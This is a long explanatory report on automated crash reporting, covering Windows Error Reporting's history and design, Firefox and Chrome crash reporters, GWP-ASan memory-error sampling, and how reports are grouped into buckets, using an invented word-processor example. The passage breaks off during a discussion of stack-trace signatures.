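# Automated crash reporting and the skewed distribution of software failures

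## What a crash report is and how automatic reporting began

In automated crash reporting, a program that stops working on a user's machine sends its maker a short technical record of what happened. The maker sorts the records by likely cause, counts them, and has its programmers work on the causes that affect the most machines. Microsoft's service, Windows Error Reporting (WER), has run since 1999 and is the main example in this report. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009), a paper by WER's builders, puts the number of computers running WER's code at about one billion. The practice is worthwhile because a small share of the flaws in a program causes most of its crashes. Whether it can work on the failures of AI systems is a newer question, and the answer depends on what the method requires of a failure.

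### What a crash leaves behind

A processor runs a program by carrying out a long series of simple instructions on data in memory. A crash begins when the processor reaches an instruction it cannot carry out, such as dividing by zero or reading from a memory address that does not exist. The processor then stops running the program and hands control to the operating system, such as Windows. If the program has no code to handle the fault, the operating system ends it. The program's memory briefly remains as it was when the fault occurred, until the operating system clears it. A crash report is data about one crash, taken largely from that memory, that the machine sends to the software's maker.

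In an invented example, a user of Notepaper 2.1, a word processor for Windows, opens a new document, types a few lines and clicks Save. This runs SaveDocument, one of Notepaper's functions (named blocks of code that each do one job and can call others). SaveDocument should add the document's name to the list of recent files that Windows keeps, but the document has no name yet, so the slot for the name's address holds zero. SaveDocument passes the zero to AddRecentFile, a function in the Windows shell, which draws the desktop. AddRecentFile passes it to memcpy, a routine that copies bytes from one place in memory to another. memcpy tries to read address zero, which ordinary programs may not read, and Windows closes Notepaper before the user's lines are saved.

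The missing check in SaveDocument is a bug, a flaw in a program that can cause many failures. A failure is one event in which a program does not do what its makers intended; Glerum and colleagues call this an "error". If 40,000 people save a nameless document this month, Notepaper has 40,000 failures and one bug. A crash is a failure in which the program, or the whole system, stops. Many failures are not crashes. For example, Notepaper could save the document with a paragraph missing and keep running.

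Each time one function calls another, the computer uses a region of memory called the stack to record where it must return. When the program crashes, the stack still holds the chain of unfinished calls, and a listing of that chain is called a stack trace. Each line of the trace is a frame, and frame 0 is the function that was running when the program crashed.

| Frame | Location on the user's machine | The same location with symbols |
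|---|---|---|
| 0 | crt.dll + 8,214 | memcpy + 14 |
| 1 | shell.dll + 52,340 | AddRecentFile + 40 |
| 2 | notepaper.exe + 41,520 | SaveDocument + 120 |
| 3 | notepaper.exe + 12,064 | RunMenuCommand + 64 |
| 4 | notepaper.exe + 1,032 | Main + 32 |

The middle column gives the module (a file of code, such as a program or shared library) and the offset, the distance in bytes from the module's start. Function names are missing because the processor doesn't need them and finished programs usually ship without them. The maker keeps them in a separate table, the symbols, which lists where each function begins. In this build of Notepaper, SaveDocument begins at byte 41,400, so byte 41,520 lies 120 bytes into it.

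Raymond Chen, an engineer at Microsoft, recalled in 2014 that an early Windows crash message gave only a raw memory address. Windows loaded its device drivers (the pieces of code that run a printer or a screen) at unpredictable places in memory, so the numbers were mostly useless to a programmer who had to explain a senior executive's crash. Chen changed the message to include the driver's name and the position of the fault inside it.

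Frame 0 shows where the program stopped, which may be some way from the mistake. In Notepaper's case, memcpy correctly used the address it was given. Microsoft's *An Annotated Dr. Watson Log File* explains, line by line, a real log in which the program stopped at the mistake itself. A test program called Bicho stopped 107 bytes into its own function DoCommand, on an instruction to read position 65,534 of a block of data that ended at 9,695.

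At the other extreme is an Excel 2.0 bug that Steven Sinofsky, who later ran Microsoft's Office group, retells in *BSoD to Watson*, part of his memoir Hardcore Software. In a Windows settings file, the heading "[Windows]" had turned into "[Sindogs]", a word that appeared in no one's code. The fault showed up only after testers had made Excel create and print charts for many hours. The team traced it to Windows drawing code that damaged the copy of the settings file in memory when someone added arrows to a chart and printed it on a dot-matrix printer. A stack trace from a failure like that would lead to whatever code next used the damaged memory.

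Programmers therefore often want more than the trace. A full dump, a copy of all the memory, includes the user's document and is too large to collect from millions of crashes. The usual compromise is a minidump, a small extract of the failed program's memory with its stack traces and list of loaded modules. Notepaper's minidump would also hold the processor's registers, the few values the processor was working on at the moment of the crash, and one of them would be the telltale zero. Crash reports are one form of telemetry, which is data that software automatically sends back about how it runs.

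### What makers could learn from their users

Before such reports existed, most makers of PC software heard of a crash only if somebody told them. AgileConnection's *Every Crash, Everywhere* (2003), a magazine article for software testers, warned that in most cases users would not take the time to report one. Sinofsky adds that people tended to blame themselves when a PC went wrong, and the messages on the screen gave them little reason to do otherwise. Windows 3.0 displayed "unrecoverable application error" above a single button marked OK. When employees of large companies called Microsoft to complain, it sent them back to their own help desk or offered them a paid call.

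Crashes were the most common subject of calls to Microsoft's support line. The customer read the codes on the screen aloud, and the support engineer typed them into a tracking system. Each month the support staff produced a report on all the crashes, and they could tell from similar memory locations that some crashes came up more often than others. This gave a rough ranking, but programmers had almost no information to help them fix the crashes, because the codes showed only where a program had stopped, not what else was in memory or running at the time. Support staff became skilled at changing one setting after another until the crash went away.

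The users who did report bugs also differed from typical users. Chris Pratley, who worked on Office at Microsoft, compared about 100 million users with the 10,000 or perhaps 100,000 who reported bugs. That is at most one user in a thousand, and many of them were software developers, whose habits differ from everyone else's. Murphy, drawing on his work on failure data at Microsoft Research, argues in *Automating Software Failure Reporting* (2004) that people who fill in bug reports well are invaluable but unrepresentative, and that the more a product sells to home users, the less representative they are.

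The programmer and essayist Joel Spolsky wrote in *Get Crash Reports from Users-Automatically!* (2004) that the crashes that came in automatically from users of his company's product were usually bugs his test lab would never have caught. The lab could not reproduce every odd PC configuration a customer might have.

There was also a mismatch in written reports between the information developers needed and the information users supplied. Bettenburg, Just and colleagues found this in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, which analysed 466 responses from developers and users of three large open-source projects. Glerum and colleagues later found that, across Windows, Office programs and other Microsoft products, a bug reported through WER was 4.5 to 5.1 times likelier to be fixed than one a person reported directly. They attributed the difference to content, since an automatic report records the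 program's internal state while a person describes what appeared on the screen. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since WER counts the reports of each bug and programmers start with the most reported.

Pressing users harder for an explanation could make things worse. Murphy describes how Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, tried to find out why its customers' system managers restarted their machines about ten times for every crash. DEC wrote a process called "why boot" that paused a restart until the manager typed in a reason. Most customers had set their servers to restart automatically, often with nobody in the room, so the pause turned short interruptions into long outages. When managers were present, they usually left the answer blank or typed something cryptic or rude.

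### From Whirlwind to Windows Error Reporting

The idea of saving a failed program's memory and studying it later is nearly as old as the computer. Glerum and colleagues trace it to 1951 and Whirlwind I, a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When a program crashed, Whirlwind displayed the contents of its memory on a cathode-ray tube as numbers in base eight, an automatic camera photographed the screen onto microfilm, and the programmer had the film the next morning. Charles Adams, who headed the group that opened the machine to outside researchers, confirms the camera and the memory dumps in his first-hand account, *A batch-processing operating system for the Whirlwind I computer* (1987). He adds that users could supply a "post-mortem request" tape specifying the information they wanted, which the operators ran if the program failed. Users went to this trouble because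 they could not sit at the console and hunt for bugs. A user's daily salary would not have paid for half a minute on the machine, and much of the outside work ran at night or at weekends.

Later systems wrote the dump to disk and then sent it over a telephone line. Murphy writes that IBM, Tandem and Digital serviced their customers' computers over such lines in the 1970s and 1980s, and that it was a natural step to have the computers send data from each crash to the manufacturer's engineers. Automatic crash reporting thus existed well before Windows, among manufacturers that had service departments and telephone connections to their customers' machines. Companies that sold software for other firms' PCs had neither, and had to wait for the internet.

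Meanwhile, Don Corbitt, a Microsoft programmer, wrote a tool that saved data about a crash to a file but did not transmit it. In Microsoft's *Why is Windows Error Reporting nicknamed “Dr. Watson”?*, Chen dates the tool to the prerelease testing of Windows 3.0, when testers sent the file in with their bug reports. In Microsoft's *What was Dr. Watson’s original name?*, he says Corbitt first named it Sherlock but had to rename it in 1991 because another debugging tool already had that name. It shipped with Windows 3.1 as Dr. Watson.

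Dr. Watson's log gave the kind of fault, the module, the registers and the stack. In a sample log from Microsoft's support article *Dr. Watson and Windows 3.1*, the word processor Write had crashed inside the module Display, so the first thing to test was a different video driver rather than Write itself. But Dr. Watson recorded a crash only if it was already running, and Windows did not start it unless the user had set it up. As a result, according to Sinofsky, support staff asked customers to restart with Dr. Watson running, try to crash the program again, and e-mail the file. This gave programmers far better evidence about single crashes, but they still had no count of how many people each bug affected.

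In December 1998, while the Office group was fixing the last bugs in Office 2000, Kirk Glerum, one of its programmers, wrote a two-page memo proposing a successor to Dr. Watson under the name DW, a joking reference to a character in the children's cartoon *Arthur*. DW would collect information about a crash and contact Microsoft over the web. If Microsoft had already fixed the bug, DW would help the user install the update. If not, it would send the stack trace and whatever else the programmers needed. Glerum complained that the company made every effort to find crashing bugs before a product shipped but very little afterwards, even though the web had made it possible to do more. He built on a PowerPoint 2000 feature that let users try to save their slides when the program crashed. The service began on a server under his desk. Its builders had to persuade customers who distrusted any PC that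 "phoned home", and a company that seemed to Sinofsky to resist putting the servers online.

The Windows group had meanwhile built a tool that analyzed the dump from a system crash to find the most likely cause. The group planned a website where administrators could upload a dump and get back a list of probable fixes. The two groups saw that the Office tool's strength in collection complemented the Windows tool's strength in diagnosis, and WER combined them. The first program to ship with WER's reporting code was MSN Explorer, Microsoft's consumer web software, and the service received its first million reports within eight months of its start in 1999. Sinofsky dates the merger later, after his group had finished the next version of Office. The accounts may be compatible if the Windows half was added gradually, though neither includes that detail.

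Glerum and colleagues claim that WER came before Talkback, a reporter that Netscape's web browser used, though they don't claim that WER was the first system to collect dumps automatically. The evidence is against their claim about Talkback. A settings file by Full Circle Software, the firm that made Talkback, has a copyright line of 1997–1998 and contains the text of Netscape's reporting window, including its Send and Don't Send buttons. According to its builders, WER added automatic diagnosis, requests for more data only when programmers needed it, and an answer to the user when a fix already existed.

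With those pieces in place, the work became a loop. The user's machine catches the crash and, if the user agrees, reports it. The maker's servers group the report with others that seem to come from the same bug, in what Microsoft's engineers call a bucket. Programmers take the largest bucket and diagnose the bug from the traces and dumps inside. For Notepaper, they would find SaveDocument in frame 2 of report after report, and a zero where an address should be. They would add the check and release version 2.2. As users install the new version, the programmers confirm the repair by watching that bucket's count fall, and they look out for any regression, a failure that the new version introduces or brings back. Then they start on whichever bucket is now the largest.

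## Catching a failure and sending the report

The loop can start only if software detects a failure. Crashes are easy to detect because the processor has already stopped and Windows is already handling the fault. Most other failures leave the program running, so somebody has to write code that recognises them. Glerum and colleagues list nine events that make a Windows machine prepare a report, and each needs its own detector.

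### What sets off a report

In an ordinary crash, a program has a fault that it has no code to handle. Windows then runs a routine that detects the crash and starts a separate program, werfault.exe, which asks the user for permission and sends the report, or holds it until the computer next connects to the internet.

A crash of the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the hardware and every other program, stops the whole machine, and the user sees a blue screen. Nothing is left running that could send a report, so Windows saves a dump in the page file, a region of the disk that it normally uses as overflow for memory. When the machine next starts, Windows finds the dump and reports it. According to *Dr. Watson*, a 2004 Microsoft blog post, the company had no idea how often blue screens appeared until it had automatic reports.

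The ordinary detector could miss crashes in which functions call one another without end, because these calls fill up the stack and the code that should handle the fault needs stack space too. Microsoft's engineers rewrote the kernel's fault handler to start werfault.exe whenever the normal handling fails, and Windows now reports these crashes.

In a hang, the program stops responding but commits no fault, for example because two of its threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) are each waiting for the other. With no fault to catch, the detector has to rely on a clock. The Windows shell reports a program that has not responded to the user for 5 seconds. Any such limit is a guess. A program that would have recovered in the sixth second is reported, while one that freezes for four seconds every minute never is. On Apple's iOS, Chromium, the open-source project on which Google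 builds its Chrome browser, saves a dump when the app's main thread hangs and discards it if the app recovers. According to Mozilla's *Crash Reporter*, the Firefox browser waits 60 seconds for a plug-in to answer a message, then saves dumps of all the processes involved and shuts the plug-in down.

WER also reports failed installations, background services that time out, and programs that call Windows functions Microsoft wants to retire. The remaining triggers are checks that programmers write into their own programs. These can catch some silent failures, which give no signal when they happen, such as the loss of a paragraph from a saved Notepaper document. SaveDocument could count the paragraphs in the saved file and send a report if the total differs from the number in the document on the screen. Glerum and colleagues call this kind of check a ship assert. A timer assert sends a report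 when a task takes longer than the programmers expected. Neither assert stops the program, and both find only the kinds of failure that a programmer anticipated.

### How much to send

A common bug can set off a trigger on a million machines in the same week, and the dumps would be mostly identical. WER therefore collects almost no data at first. The exchange between the user's machine and Microsoft's servers has up to four stages.

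1. The machine sends a bucket label, a short code built from details such as the program's name and version and the position of the fault, in an ordinary web request. If WER already has enough data about that label, the exchange ends here.
2. Otherwise the machine asks, over an encrypted connection, which data the programmers want.
3. It packs that data into a compressed file and uploads it.
4. It signals that it has finished and asks whether a solution exists.

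Over 90% of reports end after the first stage. By default, WER tries to collect three memory dumps for each bucket every 30 days. If all 40,000 of Notepaper's crashes in a month produced reports, three would include a dump and the rest would only add to a count. This works because programmers usually need just a few examples to find a bug's cause, though they need a count from as many machines as possible to judge how much it matters.

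The first stage also takes very little server work. The server answers with a fixed web page, and WER counts the labels once a day from the web servers' logs. As a result, one pair of database servers can record every failure on every Windows computer, and WER can handle well over 100 million reports a day.

When three minidumps are not enough, a programmer can file a request for more data. WER then deletes the fixed page for that bucket, so the next machines with the same label go on to the second stage. The programmer can ask for all of the program's memory, for named files or settings, or for extra checks the next time the program runs. One check records a stack trace each time the program requests memory and, when the program closes, looks for memory that the program lost track of and never freed. In a sample by Glerum and colleagues, 1,503 buckets had requests for full memory dumps and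 only 3 had requests for extra files. One team needed 100,000 dumps from a single bucket to understand a set of hangs.

Windows XP saved only a minidump when the kernel crashed. Programmers who needed more data had to change the setting on that computer and wait for another crash, which might never come. Its successor, Windows Vista, saves a complete kernel dump on the disk, extracts a minidump from it after restarting, and sends the complete dump only if WER requests it.

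### Who agrees to send one

Dumps can also contain personal data. A minidump includes the stack of every thread, and in Notepaper's case a stack might hold a sentence the user had just typed. Larger dumps add the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, where a word processor keeps the document. WER cannot identify which bytes are personal, so Microsoft collects as little of the heap as possible, sets known identifiers such as hardware serial numbers to zero, and lets its staff use the data only for debugging and improving its programs. The bucket label in the first stage contains no customer data, so the short exchange protects privacy as well as saving money.

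Microsoft made WER opt-in, so it sends nothing until the user agrees. On a company's machines, an administrator can instead turn reporting off, send the reports to the company's own server, or require every machine to report without letting employees refuse.

Many users decline to send a report or close the window. Glerum and colleagues estimate from measurements on more than 100,000 computers that Windows XP users submitted 40% to 50% of their reports. They estimate 70% to 80% for Vista, which also reported a wider range of failures. They attribute much of the rise to a new option that let users agree once to all future reports, which almost doubled the opt-in rate.

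A change like that can make software look worse than it is. If users report 45% of Notepaper's 40,000 crashes, the maker receives 18,000 reports. If they report 75%, it receives 30,000, and the bug appears to have grown by two-thirds though it hasn't changed. Something similar happened with Windows. Between January 2003 and January 2009, reports to WER grew 30-fold, while the number of computers connecting to Windows Update grew 13-fold. Reports per computer had more than doubled, yet Glerum and colleagues found that each user was having fewer failures. Vista's users were reporting a larger share of their failures, and Vista was detecting kinds of failure that XP had missed.

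The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse. How much this matters depends on what the maker wants to learn. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. In *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), Microsoft engineers used WER's kernel dumps to examine the cause, a CrowdStrike driver that read memory outside its bounds. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Talks Kernel Drivers Post CrowdStrike Outage*, those dumps came only from customers who choose to share reports. They were enough to examine the fault, but counting them would have underestimated the number of affected machines.

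### Firefox and Chrome

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, deals with the consent problem by collecting two kinds of data. When Firefox's main process crashes, its handler saves a minidump and starts a separate program, the crash reporter client. The client extracts the stack traces and sends a small message called a crash ping. It then asks the user whether to send the full crash report. If the user declines, the client deletes the dump.

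The ping contains the stack trace and non-identifying facts such as the Firefox version. The full report adds fragments of memory and, if the user agrees, the address of the open web page. According to Mozilla's *Crash reports in Firefox for Desktop*, Firefox sends pings unless the user has opted out of technical data collection. Since Firefox 136, users can also choose to have full reports sent automatically, but that setting is off by default.

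In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, the manager of Firefox's operating-system integration team explained why pings matter. About 70% of users submit a report when the whole browser crashes, and about 30% do when one tab crashes. For Firefox's many background processes, the figure is about 0.1%. The speaker demonstrated by crashing the process that decodes media, which restarted so quickly that the interruption looked like a network glitch. Firefox shows no window asking for a report after a background crash because the question would annoy people more than the failure did. The few reports that arrive come from users who have found a hidden setting that sends everything.

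These rates would badly distort a ranking based on reports alone. A bug in a background process would have to cause crashes about 700 times as often as one in the main process to produce the same number of reports. Pings largely remove that distortion. Mozilla also uses them to estimate the submission rate for the main process, dividing the number of attempted submissions by the number of crash pings.

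Mozilla collects far more crash pings than it keeps crash reports, and consent explains only part of the gap. On weekdays in one week of September 2020, it collected about 2.1 million pings a day and kept about 90,000 reports, according to *Crash pings (Telemetry) and crash reports (Socorro/Crash Stats)*. Its servers reject most reports to limit the private data they hold. According to Mozilla's *Crash pings*, they accept 10% of reports from the main release of desktop Firefox. In March 2026 a Mozilla engineer, Gabriele Svelto, posting as gabrielesvelto, estimated that there had been about 470,000 reports in the previous week and several times as many crashes.

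A ping shows where Firefox crashed, which is often enough to start an investigation, but it leaves out the contents of memory. The 2025 talk included a plan for crashes that appear in the pings but never in the reports. Firefox would ask a small number of affected users, more explicitly than usual, to send the full report. This is close to WER's approach of counting everyone's crashes and asking a few users for details.

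Chrome handles crashes with Crashpad, a library from the Chromium project. Its handler runs in a separate process, which copies the state of the crashed program, saves a dump and uploads it. Chromium's *Crashpad Overview Design* requires the user's consent before any report leaves the machine, and Chromium's code bases that consent on the user's choice about sharing usage statistics. On Android, Chrome uploads the dumps with a different component, which checks the same choice. Crashpad also puts a random client ID in each report so that the software's maker can count the users a crash affects, whereas Mozilla designed its crash reports so that nobody can trace them to a single user.

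On Apple's iOS, an app can't hand work to a separate process, so Crashpad has to run inside the app that has just crashed. According to Chromium's *iOS Crashpad Overview Design*, Crashpad cannot catch some major groups of crashes there, including those in which the app runs out of memory. An iPhone app could therefore have a serious memory problem that never appears in its Crashpad reports.

### Making silent memory errors report themselves

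Programs written in C and C++, which include most browsers and operating systems, can damage their own memory without causing a fault. A program requests a block of heap memory and frees it when finished. In a use-after-free, the program keeps using a block it has already freed, which may by then hold something else. In a buffer overflow, it reads or writes past the end of a block. The processor usually carries out the instruction because the address still belongs to the program. The program may crash much later in unrelated code, as Excel 2.0 did, or save the wrong data.

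Electric Fence, a tool from 1987, makes a program crash as soon as it makes one of these mistakes. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the processor can bar access to any page. Electric Fence puts each block on its own page with barred pages on either side, and bars the block's page too when the program frees it. A stray access to a barred page then causes a fault. But even a 40-byte block takes up a whole page, and the tool can multiply a program's memory use by 100 and slow it down by a similar factor, so nobody could ship it to customers.

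In *GWP-ASan*, Serebryany, Denton and colleagues (2023) describe how they and others reduced the overhead of the same technique enough for software in daily use. GWP-ASan, which Google introduced in 2018, guards only a tiny random sample of blocks. Its simplest version works as follows.

1. When the program starts, GWP-ASan reserves a small pool of page-sized slots, with a barred guard page on each side of every slot.
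2. It picks a random number and subtracts one each time the program requests a block. Until the number reaches zero, the program gets ordinary memory.
3. At zero, GWP-ASan places the new block in one of its slots, against either the left or the right edge, and picks another random number. If the program strays past that edge, it hits the guard page and crashes.
4. When the program frees the block, GWP-ASan bars the slot and leaves it empty for a while. Any attempt to use the old block in that time also causes a crash.
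5. GWP-ASan adds stack traces to the crash report, showing where the program requested the block and, for a use-after-free, where it freed it.

The chance of catching any one mistake is tiny, so the method works only when a mistake happens many times. If it happens n times and GWP-ASan catches each occurrence with probability p, the maker can expect about np reports, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is one in a million. A bug that occurs 5 million times a month would produce about five reports a month, and the chance of missing it that month would be under 1%. A bug that occurs 100 times a month would produce one report every 800 years or so. Serebryany and colleagues accept that the tool finds frequent bugs and misses most others.

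| Where it ran | What it found |
|---|---|
| Google's servers | More than 300 bugs reported and fixed in 2019, rising to more than 550 in 2023 |
| Chrome | 271 bugs, of which 176 might have let an attacker in |
| Apple's own software | 3,748 bug reports by September 2023, of which 1,438 led to a fix |
| Android system processes | 1,972 distinct stack traces in 60 days of 2023, of which 1,066 turned up five times or more |
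| Firefox, test version only | 9 bugs |

Apple's engineers claim a fix rate of 99%, based on 1,438 fixes and 13 bugs that they could not diagnose. The rate excludes 2,270 duplicates and 27 reports from local experiments or deleted code. It is still far higher than their rate for ordinary crash reports of memory errors, because these reports include extra stack traces. Mozilla found in an earlier experiment that its developers could fix almost every use-after-free once they knew where the program had freed the memory.

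On Google's servers, Android and Chrome, roughly half of the bugs turned up only once. A single ordinary crash report usually contains too little to act on, but a single GWP-ASan report is often enough. In Chrome, about 80% of the bugs GWP-ASan found had not already been reported from another source. Chrome's security staff screen the reports, and in one four-month period they forwarded 71%. Some of the rest were unusable because an earlier error had damaged memory long before the guarded page caught anything, so the trace made no sense.

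This causes extra crashes, because a program that might have kept running with damaged memory now stops. Android limits them by turning GWP-ASan on in only one of every 128 process launches. When GWP-ASan catches an error in another company's app, Android 14 records it, turns GWP-ASan off, unlocks the page and lets the app continue, so the maker gets a full report and the user may notice nothing.

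Windows Vista's kernel uses sampling in a similar way. On every sixteenth request for a page, it checks whether a page that should contain only zeros still does, and sends a report if not. These reports have exposed hardware faults.

### When the reporting itself fails

A software maker cannot tell an unreported crash from a program that works. A crash that happens before the reporter has loaded produces no dump, which is why Firefox sets up its handler very early in start-up. Firefox also keeps a record of the current session on disk, so if the browser exits without closing properly, it can later report the session as aborted even without a dump. But according to Mozilla, Firefox first writes that record 60 seconds after starting, so a crash in the first minute does not count as an aborted session. A bug that crashes Firefox only at start-up could therefore make it unusable and still barely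 appear in the figures.

The crash itself can also make the reporter fail. At the time of the 2025 talk, the code that wrote Firefox's dumps still ran inside the crashed process, so the dump could fail if that process had overwritten its own memory. Mozilla's engineers were moving the code out for this reason. A ping is no backup if it depends on the dump. In an old bug discussion, a Mozilla engineer confirmed that Firefox sent no ping for a crashed tab process unless it had written a dump. Mozilla can detect these losses because Firefox counts both the child processes that die unexpectedly and those that leave a dump. If the first count rises and the second does not, the reporter is missing crashes.

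Changes to the reporter can also alter the figures. The speaker at FOSDEM attributed a dip in a two-year graph of Firefox crashes to Mozilla's release of a new crash reporter that did not work properly at first. According to Mozilla's bug tracker, an early build of Firefox 149 crashed while closing because it was still submitting its own crash pings. The entry lists 169 reports from 146 installations.

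Some errors inflate the crash count. Firefox can send two pings for the same crash, one from the crash reporter client and one when the browser restarts, so Mozilla removes duplicates by matching a fingerprint of the dump. A program can also crash in a loop. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Vista desktop crash each time it started. Reports rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day, although fairly few computers were infected, and one computer sent 27,000 reports. WER received these reports only because Windows still started far enough to send them. That also let Microsoft deliver a remedy through Windows Update, and within three days the daily count had fallen below 100,000.

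## Grouping the reports that share a cause

A company that has received 18,000 crash reports about Notepaper cannot read them one by one, so its servers have to sort them into buckets automatically. Ideally, each bucket would hold every report of one bug and no others. Glerum and colleagues know of no method that achieves this. The servers have only the evidence a crash leaves behind, which can differ between machines for the same bug and be the same for two different bugs.

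Sorting therefore goes wrong in two ways. A split error spreads one bug's reports over several buckets, which makes the bug look rarer than it is and may lead two programmers to work on it separately. A merge error puts several bugs into one bucket, so a programmer may fix one of them and think the job is done. Avoiding one error tends to cause the other. Giving every report its own bucket, for example, would prevent merge errors but split every bug that had more than one report. WER combines expanding heuristics, which create more buckets, with condensing heuristics, which create fewer.

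### The label from the user's machine

The first sorting takes place on the user's machine, because most reports contain only the bucket label. For an ordinary crash, WER builds the label from seven details:

- the program's name, version and build time
- the name, version and build time of the module that crashed
- the offset of the failing instruction within that module

Notepaper's label would thus include notepaper.exe, version 2.1, crt.dll and the offset 8,214. The offset separates more reports than any other part of the label. In a sample of 300 million reports that fell into 25 million buckets, the offset accounted for 68% of the buckets and the module's name for 9%.

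A machine can compute this label without symbols, but the label causes errors of both kinds. Notepaper's failing instruction is in memcpy, which the program also uses for many other jobs. If pasting a damaged picture also passes memcpy a bad address, Notepaper crashes at the same instruction, and the two bugs get the same label.

Split errors appear when the maker rebuilds the program. Suppose SaveDocument has a second bug, a division by zero 200 bytes into the function. In version 2.1 SaveDocument begins at byte 41,400, so these crashes have the offset 41,600. The maker then adds a spelling option, which puts 300 bytes of code ahead of SaveDocument. The same division now fails at 41,900, so its crashes go into a new bucket even though SaveDocument hasn't changed. The new version number and build time would have changed the label even if the offset had stayed the same.

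WER uses other labels when an offset would be misleading. When a program hangs, WER follows the chain of threads waiting for one another, starting with the thread that handles user input, and labels the report with the thread at the end. Windows XP could not do this, so all the hangs in one version of a program shared a bucket. In Office, Microsoft gives each assert a permanent tag and uses it as the label, so the label stays the same when programmers move the assert to another part of the code.

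### Finding the responsible function

Once WER has a memory dump, its servers can sort the report again with more evidence. They use !analyze, an extension to Microsoft's Windows debugger. In 2009 it had about 100,000 lines of code and 500 heuristics, and Microsoft was adding roughly one heuristic a week. The most important heuristics look for the function that probably caused the crash by giving each stack frame a priority from 0 to 5.

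| Priority | Kind of function |
|---|---|
| 0 | Functions that are never the cause, such as memcpy |
| 1 | The core of the operating system, such as the kernel |
| 2 | Core device drivers |
| 3 | Other operating-system code, such as the shell |
| 4 | Most other code, including applications |
| 5 | Functions known to have triggered the failure, such as one that called an assert |

The program starts at frame 0 and works down the stack. It changes its choice only when it reaches a frame with a higher priority than every frame above it. This works as follows on Notepaper's stack.

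1. memcpy has priority 0 and is the first candidate.
2. AddRecentFile, in the shell, has priority 3 and replaces memcpy.
3. SaveDocument, in the application, has priority 4 and replaces AddRecentFile.
4. RunMenuCommand also has priority 4. This equals SaveDocument's priority but does not exceed it, so the choice stands.
5. Main has priority 4 as well, and the search ends with SaveDocument.

The search selects the topmost frame among those with the highest priority. If a lower frame with equal priority could replace it, the search would select Main in almost every Notepaper crash and put nearly all the program's bugs in one bucket. The crash from the damaged picture has a different application function below memcpy, so the server can use a dump to separate the two bugs that the label merged. The server cannot separate them in reports that contain only a label.

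The server also regroups the reports that the rebuild separated. Microsoft keeps the symbols for every release of its programs, and usually for every daily build, on a symbol server that !analyze can use. With the symbols for both versions of Notepaper, !analyze would translate 41,600 in the old version and 41,900 in the new one to SaveDocument + 200, and the reports could share a bucket. If the maker changed the code near the start of SaveDocument, the reports would separate again unless the grouping ignored the position and used only the function's name.

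The priorities are based on the assumption that widely used code is less likely to be at fault than an application. If AddRecentFile had a bug and crashed when given a valid name, the frame rule would still choose SaveDocument. Crashes in other programs that call AddRecentFile would go into separate buckets, so one bug in the shell would look like many bugs in applications. The rule also fails on delayed crashes like Excel 2.0's, because the function that damaged the memory may no longer be on the stack.

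Other heuristics catch some of these cases. The server puts reports from machines with a driver known to corrupt the kernel's memory into special buckets. It also compares the fragments of program code in a dump with Microsoft's archived copies. If one bit differs, the machine probably has bad memory. If several words differ, a device has probably written data to the wrong place. In either case the machine was running damaged code, so debugging the program would waste time.

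Microsoft keeps the minidumps from kernel crashes for six months. When its engineers improve a heuristic, they run !analyze again on the affected dumps and move the reports to better buckets.

### How often WER sorts wrongly

Glerum and colleagues estimated the split errors from an internal trial of Office 2010, three weeks after 9,000 Microsoft employees had installed it. They counted the reports in buckets that programmers had traced to a bug that already had a bucket, then added the reports that were alone in their buckets.

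| Program | In a second bucket | Alone in a bucket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 7.7% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Excel | 17.2% | 4.4% | 21.6% |
| Word | 19.3% | 8.8% | 28.1% |
| PowerPoint | 30.6% | 6.2% | 36.8% |

The totals depend on the assumption that every one-report bucket is a mistake. Glerum and colleagues base it on ten years' experience with large samples, in which real bugs always turned up more than once. But the trial was small, with 9,000 users over three weeks. A bug that crashes one user in 90,000 in a three-week period has about a 10% chance of appearing in the trial and, if it appears, about a 95% chance of appearing only once. On a billion computers, the same bug would cause some 11,000 crashes in three weeks. The assumption is therefore doubtful for the trial, though reasonable for the whole of Windows.

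GWP-ASan caught many bugs only once, but this does not disprove the assumption, because the tool samples so few memory allocations that those bugs may have occurred many times. Some lone reports probably come from faulty hardware rather than from software bugs.

When buckets with only one report are excluded, the split errors range from 7.7% to 30.6%. These figures could be too low, because programmers discover a second bucket for the same bug only when they examine that bucket, and after three weeks they had probably not examined most of the small ones. So although Glerum and colleagues call their totals an upper bound, the true rate could be higher or lower.

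Glerum and colleagues measured merge errors by counting the kernel crashes that improved heuristics later moved to a different bucket. These made up between 0.01% and 3.66% of kernel crashes each month from January 2008 to June 2009. In a later version of the paper, they say that WER sorted up to 14% of all 2008 kernel crashes wrongly in this way. This looks like a mistake, because the share for a whole year cannot be higher than the share for its worst month. The 14% may come from adding up the twelve monthly percentages for 2008, which total 14.35. Judith Bishop of Microsoft Research gives a figure of up to 4% in her slides *Maintaining Software in the Billions* (2010). All these figures leave out merges that no later heuristic exposed.

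Bishop adds the 4% to a figure of up to 40% for split errors and asks whether a system can work if its bucketing is wrong 44% of the time. She answers that Microsoft has billions of reports and can throw away a few million. This is convincing for common bugs. If a bug causes a million reports and 37% of them go into other buckets, its main bucket still has 630,000 and stays near the top of the list. Merge errors also tend to correct themselves, because once programmers fix the larger bug in a bucket, reports of the smaller one keep arriving and become the majority.

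Collecting more reports helps less when a bug's reports are spread over hundreds of buckets, because each bucket may stay too small to attract a programmer's attention.

### Comparing whole stack traces

WER's frame rule reduces a stack to one function. Many other tools use more of the stack trace. The simplest way is to turn the trace into a signature, a short code that is the same whenever the chosen frames are the same. The tool's developer has to choose how many frames to include. If Notepaper's signature used all five frames, saving with a keyboard shortcut would give a different signature from saving through the menu, so crashes caused by the missing check in SaveDocument would be split between two buckets. If it used only the top two frames, memcpy and AddRecentFile, those crashes would share a bucket with crashes from any other bug that passed AddRecentFile a bad name. Three frames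 would be right for this bug, but not for every bug.

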